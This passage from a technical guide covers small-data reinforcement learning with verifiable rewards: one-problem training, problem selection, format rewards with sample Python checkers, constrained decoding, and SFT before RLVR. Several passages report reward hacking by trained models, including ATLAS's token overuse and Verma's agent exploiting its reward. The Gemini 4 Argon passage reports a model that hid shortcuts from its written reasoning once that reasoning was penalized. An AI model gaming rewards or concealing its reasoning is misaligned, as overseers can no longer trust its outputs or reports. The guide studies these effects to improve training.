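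### From one problem to sixteen

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the six mathematics benchmarks. The single problem is the sail problem, and the sets of four and sixteen come from the variance ranking.

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
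| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the Math models' extra mathematical pretraining, got about two thirds of the full set's gain from one problem and 95% from sixteen. The distilled model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, got 59% from one problem and 90% from sixteen. Its run with one problem began to get worse after about 100 steps, while the runs with four and sixteen kept improving for longer. Labeling sixteen problems takes little more work than labeling one, so there is little practical reason to stop at one.

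Llama gained only 1.5 points from one problem, and the way the researchers chose checkpoints (saved versions of the model) makes even that doubtful. They saved one every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same six benchmarks. If twenty equally good checkpoints each had a random error of one point, the best would look almost two points better than it is. Small technical differences also affect scores. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% as downloaded and 19.6% after the training software saved it at a different numerical precision. These effects are too small to explain a gain of 17 points, and they don't much affect the comparison between one problem and 1,209, because the researchers chose checkpoints the same way for both.

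### Where the model is already strong

The gains in that table depend heavily on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is because training on one problem works only if the model is already good at the kind of task being tested. The paper measures how good the model already is by its pass@k on the test problems before this training.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained for 300 steps on mathematics and on logic puzzles. By the paper's measure, Qwen was strong in mathematics and Llama was weak. Both were strong on two parts of the KOR-Bench reasoning test, Operation (which defines new mathematical symbols) and Counterfactual (which asks questions about an invented world), and weak on the other logic tests. The table compares training on one problem, chosen by the variance method, with training on the full set.

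| Test | Qwen: untrained | One problem | Full set | Llama: untrained | One problem | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| SynLogic (35 kinds of puzzle) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 39.9 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 49.1 |

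The results fit the claim. Training on one problem helped the strong combinations and had no effect on the weak ones or made them slightly worse. Training on the full set still produced large gains on the weak combinations, so RLVR can teach these tasks and the one-problem failures had another cause.

The logic results are weaker evidence than they look, though. Qwen never solved the selected logic puzzle, so its reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps. Any method that learns from differences in reward would fail on that puzzle, however strong the model was. It is also unclear how the same run could have raised Qwen's Operation score by 42 points. Random rewards raised that score by 26 points in another of the paper's experiments, so much of the gain probably didn't come from solving the training problem. The paper also gives no pass@k cut-off between strong and weak, and Qwen's first-attempt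 score was higher on BBH, a "weak" test, than on MATH500, a "strong" one.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues chose two puzzles that the models could sometimes solve, one about sorting words in a changed alphabet and one about matching brackets. Qwen initially solved the sorting puzzle in 5 of 16 attempts and the bracket puzzle in 1 of 16. Both models learned the puzzle they were trained on within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same kind, but not on other kinds.

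One example can teach a model a kind of task it already does occasionally. School mathematics may behave like a single kind of task for a model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, which would explain why training on a sail problem helps with number theory. Most small datasets probably don't have this advantage. If a company receives invoices in twelve layouts, its training set should include several invoices in each layout, even if the model learned the first layout from one.

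### A hundred mixed problems or five hundred easy ones

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) tested training sets closer in size to what a small project would have. In *Learning from Less*, presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys, they trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose problems a program can generate. In the counting problems, the model works out, for example, how many even numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3. In the graph problems, it finds things like the longest path through a network. In the spatial problems, it works out where a particle ends up after a series of moves and turns.

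They graded difficulty by giving each problem to ten language models. A problem counted as easy if at least two thirds of the models solved it, hard if at most a third did, and medium otherwise. They then trained on 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or split equally among the three levels. The test sets mixed all three levels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
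|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graph, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graph, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 mixed counting problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to five times better sample efficiency. On spatial problems, training on 100 mixed ones scored 3.5 points higher than training on 500 easy ones. With 200 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fivefold figure is only a rough estimate. The paper's text also gives higher accuracies for the mixed counting runs than its table does (50.0, 50.5 and 40.0), though with the same drop at 500 problems.

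The model did worse after training on 100 easy counting problems than with no training. Its reward on validation problems rose to 0.89 at step 150, then fell to 0.59 by step 300, while the gradients (the corrections to the weights) grew to more than 850 times their usual size. The model was getting more answers wrong, not just formatting them badly. Bauer and colleagues tested the model at the end of training, so the version from step 150 might have scored much better.

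The researchers suggest that stable training needs somewhere between 100 and 200 easy problems, or fewer if the difficulty varies. One collapse is weak evidence for this, because they ran each configuration only once and an unlucky random seed could have produced the same result.

The mixed counting scores probably dropped at 500 problems because of the training schedule. Every counting run lasted 300 steps, regardless of dataset size. If the listed batch size of eight refers to problems, the model saw each problem 24 times in the 100-problem dataset but fewer than five times in the 500-problem dataset. Validation scores with mixed problems were still rising at step 300. More data didn't help in 300 steps, but it might have with longer training.

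On the graph task, mixed difficulty didn't help because the model often reached the 2,048-token output limit before giving an answer. The verifier couldn't extract an answer from 59–65% of the outputs in the easy runs and 67–73% in the mixed ones, where the graphs were larger. An unfinished output got a penalty even if the reasoning so far was correct, so hard problems are useful only if the token limit lets the model finish them.

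The study didn't include SFT, so it can't show whether SFT would have made better use of the same 100 problems. Difficulty also changed together with graph size, the number of steps and the types of operation, so the benefit of the mixed sets may come from variety as much as from difficulty. But including some medium and hard problems takes no extra work when a program produces the labels, and the result makes sense because easy problems soon produce groups in which every answer is right, leaving GRPO no reward differences to learn from.

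### Selecting problems from a larger pool

Someone with several thousand problems may want to train on only the best ones. *LIMR*, by Li and colleagues, scores each problem by how closely its reward follows the average reward over the K passes of an initial training run:

$$s = 1 - \frac{(r_1 - m_1)^2 + \dots + (r_K - m_K)^2}{(1 - m_1)^2 + \dots + (1 - m_K)^2}$$

where r_1 to r_K are the problem's rewards in the K passes, and m_1 to m_K are the average rewards over all problems in the same passes. Suppose the average reward goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A problem that goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.96. One that the model always solves scores exactly 0, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. One that always earns a reward of 0 scores 0.43. Li and colleagues kept every problem above 0.6, which left 1,389 of 8,523. Like the variance ranking, this favors problems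 that the model learns to solve during training.

The selected problems gave an average of 58.1% on the three mathematics tests, matching the 57.0% from training on the full set. Their 8.7-point lead over a random selection probably overstates the benefit of choosing problems. The random subset brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 66.0% on MATH500, but in the one-problem study the same model reached 76.0% with 16 random problems and 79.2% with the sail problem alone. The two studies used different problem pools and training algorithms, but it's unlikely that 1,389 random competition problems train a model less well than 16. The random run in *LIMR* may have gone badly.

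Other comparisons show smaller benefits from selecting problems. In the one-problem study, training on 16 selected problems gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones. Wu and colleagues found that training on the selected problem beat training on a random one by 6.5 points on MATH500 with Qwen, but not with Llama. Confirming differences of this size requires repeated runs. In a larger experiment on mathematics and chat, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that two runs that differed only in their random seed scored up to 2.1 points apart on most benchmarks and 4.0 points apart on one.

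A newer method, from *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the initial training run by sampling several answers to each problem from the untrained model. If the problems have labels, the method keeps those whose pass rate lies in a chosen range and ranks them by how uncertain the model is. If they don't, it ranks them all by uncertainty, asks a person to label a few from different parts of the ranking, and uses those few to decide which of the others to label, leave out or train on without a label. The second version is more useful to someone short of labels, because the first saves only computation.

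In one set of benchmark tests, the framework used 57.9% of the training data and labels for 29.3%, and did better than full supervision. In a business application concerned with model safety, training on 13% to 30.7% of the relevant data preserved the main safety scores and converged in 63–75% fewer steps. Both results come from comparing the selected data with the full set. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would test the selection method better, since much of the full set may have been redundant.

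Selecting problems helps little when only 200 are available. With so few, sampling the untrained model is mainly useful for finding wrong labels and problems that are far too hard.

### How many passes

A small dataset means more passes through the same problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how much this repetition hurts performance. They fixed the total number of problems shown to the model and varied how many were distinct, keeping the mix of difficulty the same. A total of 20,000, for instance, could be 20,000 problems shown once each or 800 problems shown 25 times each. They ran each setup three times with GRPO on mathematics.

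Accuracy on new problems didn't get significantly worse with up to 25 passes over the training problems, but the model clearly overfitted with 100. Using each problem 25 times is therefore a reasonable default in mathematics, and it allows an equally long training run with a twenty-fifth as many problems. The limit may be different for other tasks.

The one-problem runs went far past 100 passes without this damage, but they used an entropy bonus, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint instead of the last. On larger datasets, progress can stop long before 25 passes. In Chen and colleagues' study of overtraining, accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at around 72% after about five passes through the MATH training set, while training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1% over the next fifteen passes. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts,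 up from 16% at the start. Chen and colleagues' proposed method shifts training away from problems the model can already solve, and it improved pass@k on average over a wide range of k.

Five passes through 7,500 problems and 25 passes through 1,500 both show the model 37,500 problems, counting repeats. The number of passes therefore can't be compared between datasets of different sizes, and finding the best place to stop requires testing during the run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write code in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that a program meets its specification. The run made about 13 passes and 200,000 verifier calls, which at eight attempts per prompt implies roughly 1,900 prompts. The reward on validation problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and later training showed signs of over-optimization.

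### Planning a run with 300 problems

A sensible split of 300 labeled problems is 200 for training, 50 for choosing a checkpoint and 50 for the final test, with every kind of problem represented in each part. The checkpoint and test problems should be separate because, as the one-problem study shows, a score used to choose the checkpoint is too optimistic as a final result.

Fifty problems give a rough measurement. At 50% accuracy, with one attempt per problem, the standard error is 7 percentage points. Sampling each problem eight times reduces the error from random variation between attempts, but not the error from having only 50 problems. Comparing checkpoints on the same 50 problems is more precise, because differences in problem difficulty largely cancel.

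The next step is to sample the untrained model 16 times on each training problem, or 3,200 outputs in all. The labels of problems the model never solves need checking, especially where it keeps giving the same answer. If many outputs reach the length limit, the limit should be raised before training. Among the remaining problems, it makes sense to keep a range of difficulty, with mostly problems that the model sometimes solves. A few unsolved ones can stay in case the model learns to solve them later, but they waste computation until it does.

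With eight rollouts per problem, 25 passes through 200 problems take 40,000 rollouts, compared with a million or more in the one-problem runs. A sampling temperature of 1.0, used by both Wu and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues, is a reasonable starting point. An entropy bonus is worth trying if the model soon solves nearly all the training problems and the validation score stops rising. It needs a small coefficient and frequent checks, because too large a bonus makes the outputs random. Saving the model after every pass or two makes it possible to recover from a collapse like the one with 100 easy counting problems.

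RLVR takes much more computation than SFT. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), SFT took less than five minutes on one consumer GPU, and each RLVR run that followed took about nine hours. Bauer and colleagues needed 5 to 12 hours on four data-center GPUs for each run. If worked solutions are available, SFT is therefore a quick first experiment. RLVR experiments should include at least two runs with different seeds, because a gain of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance.

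## Rewarding the output format

A training run on 300 well-chosen problems can still fail if the verifier can't find the answers. If the model solves the pencil problem and ends with "so 69 pencils are left, or 5 full boxes and 9 loose ones", a verifier that takes the last number reads 9 and marks a correct solution as wrong. Developers therefore tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box or a pair of tags. Software that uses the output also needs a predictable format. For example, an accounting program can import a JSON record with an invoice number and a total, but it can't import a paragraph describing the invoice.

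A format reward scores the model's output on whether it has the required structure, regardless of content. It needs no labels, and the code takes a few minutes to write. Its effect on training is hard to predict because GRPO can turn a reward with a small weight into a strong signal.

### Two short checkers

This Python function checks that an output consists of one block of reasoning followed by one answer:

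```python
import re

PATTERN = re.compile(
    r"\s*<reasoning>(.+?)</reasoning>\s*<answer>(.+?)</answer>\s*",
    re.DOTALL)
TAGS = ("<reasoning>", "</reasoning>", "<answer>", "</answer>")

def tag_format(output):
    once_each = all(output.count(tag) == 1 for tag in TAGS)
    return 1.0 if once_each and PATTERN.fullmatch(output) else 0.0
```

The count matters because the pattern alone would also match an output with two answer blocks, which would let the model give two guesses.

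For the invoice reader, the checker parses the output as JSON and then looks at the fields:

```python
import json

def json_format(output):
    try:
        record = json.loads(output)
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0
    valid = (isinstance(record, dict)
             and set(record) == {"invoice_number", "total"}
             and isinstance(record["invoice_number"], str)
             and type(record["total"]) in (int, float))
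    return 1.0 if valid else 0.0
```

This check rejects a record with "Here is the invoice:" in front of it, a record with a missing or extra field, and a total written as text, but it accepts a total of 0 for every invoice. The tag checker is just as easy to satisfy because it accepts a reasoning block that contains only a single space.

Both functions give no credit for a partly correct format. When Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics in *PrAg-PO*, they counted the required tags, gave partial credit when only some were present, and ignored their order. The models learned the right order anyway, so a strict pattern may be unnecessary during training even if the final software needs one.

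### Added, gated and implicit rewards

There are three common ways to combine format with accuracy. An added reward pays for the format whether or not the answer is right. A gated reward pays for the format only if the answer is right. With an implicit reward, there is no separate payment, but the verifier looks for the answer only in the required place, so a right answer anywhere else scores zero. With 1 point for accuracy and a format weight of 0.1, the rewards are:

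| Design | Right, well formed | Right, badly formed | Wrong, well formed | Wrong, badly formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gated | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a weight of 0.1, an added format reward can produce advantages as large as those from correct answers. In a group of four rollouts where every answer is wrong and two are well formed, the added rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.001 would give practically the same result. With gated or implicit rewards, all four rollouts would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

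Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the same cancellation in *Video-ToC* when they tried to give larger rewards for questions that need more reasoning. If every right answer in a group gets a reward of γ and every wrong one gets 0, the advantages don't depend on γ. They therefore multiplied the advantages by γ after dividing by the standard deviation. The same method would work for format. In groups with no right answer, multiplying the advantages by 0.1 would restore the intended weight. Leaving out the division, as some variants of GRPO do, would shrink these advantages to ±0.05.

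The weight has the expected effect once a group contains a correct answer. Suppose one answer is correct and well formed, one is wrong and well formed, and two are wrong and badly formed. The total rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.464.

| Rollout | Added | Gated | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, well formed | −0.43 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
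| Wrong, badly formed (each of two) | −0.65 | −0.65 + 0.07 = −0.58 | −0.58 |

Here the added reward only softens the penalty for the wrong answer with the right layout.

How much the cancellation matters depends on how often the model succeeds. If 1% of its attempts are right and half are laid out correctly, about 92% of groups of eight have no right answer but include both correct and incorrect layouts. Nearly all of the early training then teaches layout, at full strength. This phase may be short, because models learn layouts quickly, and once every rollout is well formed, they all get the same 0.1, which drops out of the advantages.

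An added format reward is therefore most useful when the model rarely uses the required format at the start. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems but puts only one answer in ten in the right place. An implicit reward would go to about 2% of rollouts, and only 15% of groups of eight would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. If the model always used the format, 83% of groups would. Rewarding the format separately gets the model to that point sooner. The risk is greatest with very hard problems, where the model may only ever be rewarded for its format.

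If the model already follows the format nearly every time, an implicit reward is enough. It is also the simplest design, and wrong answers get no reward.

A gated reward suits a model that gets answers right but formats them inconsistently. It needs a verifier that can read badly formatted answers, for example by searching the whole output for a number. If the verifier reads only what is inside the tags, no badly formatted answer can count as right, and the gate adds nothing to the implicit design because rewards of 1.1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. In a group where all four answers are right and two are well formatted, a gated reward gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so it trains the format at full strength even though the group provides no signal about accuracy.

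Gating also helps when a reward has several parts. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a search agent that learned to exploit its five-part reward. Verma advises gating the other parts on correctness once this happens. If the reward rises while the test score falls, the first step in the book's troubleshooting guide is to check each part of the reward separately. It makes sense to log accuracy and format as two curves from the start of training, since their sum can hide which one is improving.

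### Removing the format reward

The best evidence on whether a format reward is worth having comes from studies that trained the same model with and without one. *TPRU* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a model to follow processes shown in pictures, such as by putting shuffled photographs of a LEGO build in order. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about videos, and *STVG-R1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained one to find when an event happens in a video and who or what is involved. *ATLAS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added five special words to a model's vocabulary, each standing for a visual operation such as drawing a line. All four started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-only Qwen model of similar size to decide which of two answers is better.

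| Study | Measure | With format reward | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accuracy on picture sequences | 75.7 | 74.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Average accuracy on three video tests | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy on BLINK, a visual reasoning test | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct verdicts overturned by an irrelevant cue (lower is better) | 10.8 | 13.6 |

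Zhang and colleagues published only training curves, which were nearly identical with and without the reward. They explain that Qwen2.5-VL already handles the required tags well, so a format reward adds little. In *Video-ToC*, the model had learned the format from SFT on 1,000 worked examples, and the prompt also specified it. All of its test outputs were well formed with or without the format reward. Tan and colleagues also point out that a right answer outside the tags may score zero, so their design rewards the format implicitly. They left the separate format reward out of their final method.

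The 1.3-point drop in *TPRU* is only six questions on a test of 461, and each version was run once. Scores on two other tests also fell by about a point, which suggests a real effect, but a different random seed could also cause drops of this size. The starting model and the tags were much like those in *STVG-R1*, where removing the reward made no visible difference.

A difference of one point can still matter when comparing methods. Gao and colleagues also trained the model with SFT, which scored 72.9%, so GRPO led by 2.8 points with the format reward and 1.5 without it. The lead also shrank by about half on the other two tests. When a paper reports that RLVR leads by two or three points, part of that lead may come from extra training in output format.

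*ATLAS* had the same 1.3-point drop, with a clearer cause. Guo and colleagues found that without the format reward, the model less reliably gave a final answer that their program could read. Their test seems to penalize unreadable answers heavily. The untrained model scored 0.0% on BLINK's two-option questions about camera movement, where random guessing would score about 50%, most likely because the program failed to read its answers. SFT on 178,000 examples did not make the format fully reliable here, although 1,000 were enough in *Video-ToC*, so the number of examples is a poor guide to whether a model still needs a format reward.

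The judge study is the only one in which the format may have affected the reasoning itself. Zhou and colleagues deducted half a point for a wrong format. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, this has the same effect as adding half a point for the right one. They tested the judge by adding a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a confident tone or an invented citation, and counting how many of its correct verdicts changed. They argue that without the format penalty, the model tended to skip the written reasoning and go straight to a verdict, which made it easier to mislead.

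One of their other experiments fits this explanation. When they first trained the model on verdicts without reasoning, 14.3% of its correct verdicts changed, close to the 13.6% without the format penalty. But when the model learned from reasoning written by Google's Gemini instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 14.1% changed, so the choice of teacher alone can make a difference of three points. Results on general tests of judging ability were mixed. Without the penalty, agreement with the reference verdicts fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and by about 2 points on RewardBench, but rose by 2.7 points on RMB and 1.6 on RM-Bench.

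Whether the starting model already used the format reliably explains most of these differences. Anyone who has sampled the model to measure its success rate can run the format checker on the same outputs. If 98% or more are well formed, a separate format reward is unlikely to help. If many are malformed, it helps to read a few before adding one. Outputs that ran out of tokens before the answer block call for a higher token limit, because a format reward would push the model to write less.

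### How format rewards go wrong

The clearest failure is when a model earns the format reward but gets worse at the task. This happened to the smallest model in Steringa's thesis, which learned the required tags but stopped working through the problems. Adding the format reward to the reward for correctness makes this possible, because when a model rarely solves a problem, a short wrong answer in the right format earns more than a long attempt that never reaches the closing tag.

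A gate reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Guo and colleagues rewarded their model for using the special visual words only if the final answer was right, and subtracted a penalty for overuse. When they removed the penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these words per output, compared with an average of 4.8 in the usual *ATLAS* outputs. Accuracy on BLINK fell from 51.3% to 47.0%, a much larger drop than when they removed the format reward.

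They call this reward hacking, but by their description an output earns the same reward for one special word as for twenty. Part of the cause may be an extra term in their training objective, which makes the special words more likely whenever an output scores above its group's average. Either way, a rule that requires "at least one" of something should usually have an upper limit too.

Training with a single format may also make a long run less stable. Lu and colleagues trained small models on 8,523 mathematics problems with a mixture of prompts. Some prompts specified tagged blocks, some free text, and some an extra block in which the model checks its work. Each prompt had its own format reward. Comparison runs with one fixed prompt collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while the mixed runs could continue past 2,000.

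When Lu and colleagues kept the mixture of prompts but removed the format rewards, accuracy was lower throughout and training collapsed at about step 1,500. The model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free text whatever the prompt asked for. Removing the format rewards made the collapse come earlier in this case, probably because the outputs had all become alike again, as they do in training with one prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether a very strict format rule would cause a collapse by itself.

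Rewarding a fixed format can also teach a model to use it when a user asks for something else. If every training prompt asks for a JSON record, a model that always writes JSON gets the same reward as one that writes JSON only when asked. A user who later asks for a one-sentence summary may then get a record with two fields. The same can happen with reporting habits, such as ending every answer with a confidence score or a list of completed checks.

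Varying the requests during training should help, because the model then has to read the prompt to earn the reward. After their mixed training, Lu and colleagues gave one model the same problem with three prompts, and it followed the layout specified in each. This variety needs no new labels, because one labeled invoice can be paired with requests for JSON, a table row and a plain sentence, each with its own checker. A few requests for other formats also belong in the validation set, since a test with only JSON requests can't detect the habit.

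A format reward can require a block of reasoning, but it shouldn't score the content of that reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

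### When the output must match a schema

A format reward makes valid output more likely, which may not be enough. If an invoice reader handles 10,000 documents a day and 99% of its records are valid, someone has to deal with 100 broken ones daily. For a strict schema, constrained decoding is usually the better tool, and it needs no training or examples. Before the model chooses each token, a program sets the probability of every token that couldn't continue a valid record to zero. After the field name "total" and its colon, for example, the model can write a digit or a minus sign but not a quotation mark. The result is valid unless it reaches the length limit before the closing bracket.

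Constrained decoding doesn't ensure that the total is right, and a schema that puts the total first can make it wrong, because the model can't write down the subtotals before answering. To avoid this, the schema can put the subtotals first, or the constraint can start only after the model has finished reasoning. The schema should also allow an empty value for a total that the model can't read. Otherwise the model has to invent a number, and the record will be valid even though the model failed to read the total.

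Someone who combines constrained decoding with RLVR should also use it during training, so that the model is trained under the conditions in which it will be used. The training code then has to apply the same restrictions when it calculates token probabilities. Otherwise, the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula compares probabilities from two different distributions, and the updates will be wrong even before the model has changed.

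SFT teaches the layout and the content together. If the labels are already complete records, they can be used as training targets unchanged, and every example shows the model the field names, their order and the number format. Sagtani and Garg's small model learned to write its JSON reports this way. But the model also learns inconsistencies in the records, so if a tenth of them have the total as text, it will sometimes do the same. Running the JSON checker on the training records before SFT takes seconds and finds these errors.

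That leaves format rewards for rules that a schema can't easily express and the available examples don't show, such as giving reasons before a verdict or keeping a summary under fifty words. For the invoice reader, a sensible order is to write the schema, turn on constrained decoding, and then measure how many totals are right. If the records are valid but the totals are wrong, the labels should go towards improving accuracy, through SFT or an accuracy reward, because a format reward would reward something the model already does.

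## Combining a few worked solutions with a reward

Many small projects have a few worked solutions and a larger set of problems with only a checkable answer. For example, an accountant might have explained 40 difficult invoices in full and recorded only the totals of 600 others. The usual approach is to run SFT on the worked solutions and then RLVR on the answers. Several methods from 2026 instead use the worked solutions during RLVR, or rewrite them first.

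### What DeepSeek's cold start added

R1-Zero, which learned without demonstrations, mixed English with Chinese in its output and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the same pretrained model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of demonstrations, a stage called the cold start. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users preferred conversational reasoning in one language.

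The demonstrations came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. A small project can't copy this cold start because it depended on an earlier RLVR run with about 208,000 questions.

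*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After RLVR | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

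The cold start alone brought AIME accuracy to 59.0%, compared with 15.6% at the start of the R1-Zero run. RLVR added 15 points, but the model still scored slightly below R1-Zero. Part of that shortfall may come from an extra reward for sticking to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance. The model matched R1-Zero, at 78.1%, only after SFT on about 800,000 more examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning then raised its score to 79.8%. So the cold start clearly made the model easier to use and probably helped with programming, but these scores don't show that it raised the limit on what RLVR could achieve in mathematics.

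### Why SFT first can help

A weaker model has more to gain, because SFT can raise its success rate enough for RLVR to work. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 mathematics problems, then 500 steps of GRPO on the answers to the same problems. GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score from 33.9% after SFT to 43.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 52.2% to 57.0%.

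After SFT, Llama began GRPO with a training reward of about 60%. If every problem had that success rate, 98% of groups of eight would contain both correct and incorrect answers. SFT also taught Llama the format. Earlier researchers had simplified the prompt because Llama couldn't follow the full one, but after SFT it did so without trouble.

Several earlier papers had reported that mixing SFT and RLVR throughout training works better than running one after the other. Limozin and colleagues found that two software bugs had weakened the SFT runs in many of those comparisons. One was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients, but DeepSpeed's option for keeping the optimizer in CPU memory passed on only the first piece's gradient. Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score from 48.3% to 54.0%. SFT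 results from late 2024 onward that used this option may be too low, and anyone using it should check that their version of DeepSpeed has the fix.

With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by GRPO beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. But that comparison used 46,000 demonstrations, and a few dozen may not raise the success rate nearly as much. The GRPO stage can also add little, as in Sagtani and Garg's short run, where it gained less than half a point over SFT alone.

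### When SFT goes on too long

SFT makes the demonstrator's next token more likely and the alternatives less likely. After enough passes, the model may write almost the same solution every time it attempts a given problem. Its rollouts for that problem then tend to be all correct or all wrong, which gives GRPO little training signal. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model would benefit from learning.

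In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to see how SFT affects later RLVR. In one case, making eight passes over the demonstrations instead of two raised the score after SFT but visibly lowered it after RLVR. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after SFT rose for up to four passes, but its score after RLVR stopped improving at two. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT lowered the final score.

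This seems to contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, who got their best results from 16 or more passes over 400 long solutions. But they measured the model right after SFT. Someone who plans to add RLVR should save the model after every pass or two and choose among the saved versions by a different measure.

Pass@k with a large k best predicted how models ranked after RLVR. Among versions of Llama3-8B trained with different amounts of SFT, the ranking after RLVR had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking by pass@1, 0.95 with the ranking by pass@64, and 0.94 with the ranking by loss on held-out demonstrations. When the versions were trained on different demonstrations, pass@64 still predicted the ranking well, but the loss was no longer a fair comparison.

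If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose one version of a model solves each of ten problems in 2 of 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 12.5% and its pass@8 is 77%. Another version always solves two of the problems and never solves the others, so both numbers are 20%. The second version looks better after SFT because its pass@1 is higher, but on these problems it would give GRPO no groups that mix correct and incorrect attempts. Measuring pass@1 and pass@8 this way on 50 validation problems takes 800 outputs per saved version, and the results will be noisier than the published ones, which used 256 attempts per problem.

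Other researchers have changed the SFT loss to keep outputs varied. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), RLVR improved the model faster and reached a higher score after the modified SFT than after ordinary SFT. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds a term that favors diversity and reports an average gain of 2.06 points on Llama-3.2-3B. *PriFT* (2026) illustrates the problem with an SFT variant called DFT, which produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT did, but one that gained less from RLVR, especially in pass@16. Stopping SFT earlier needs no new code, so it is worth trying first.

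### FEST: 128 demonstrations alongside RLVR

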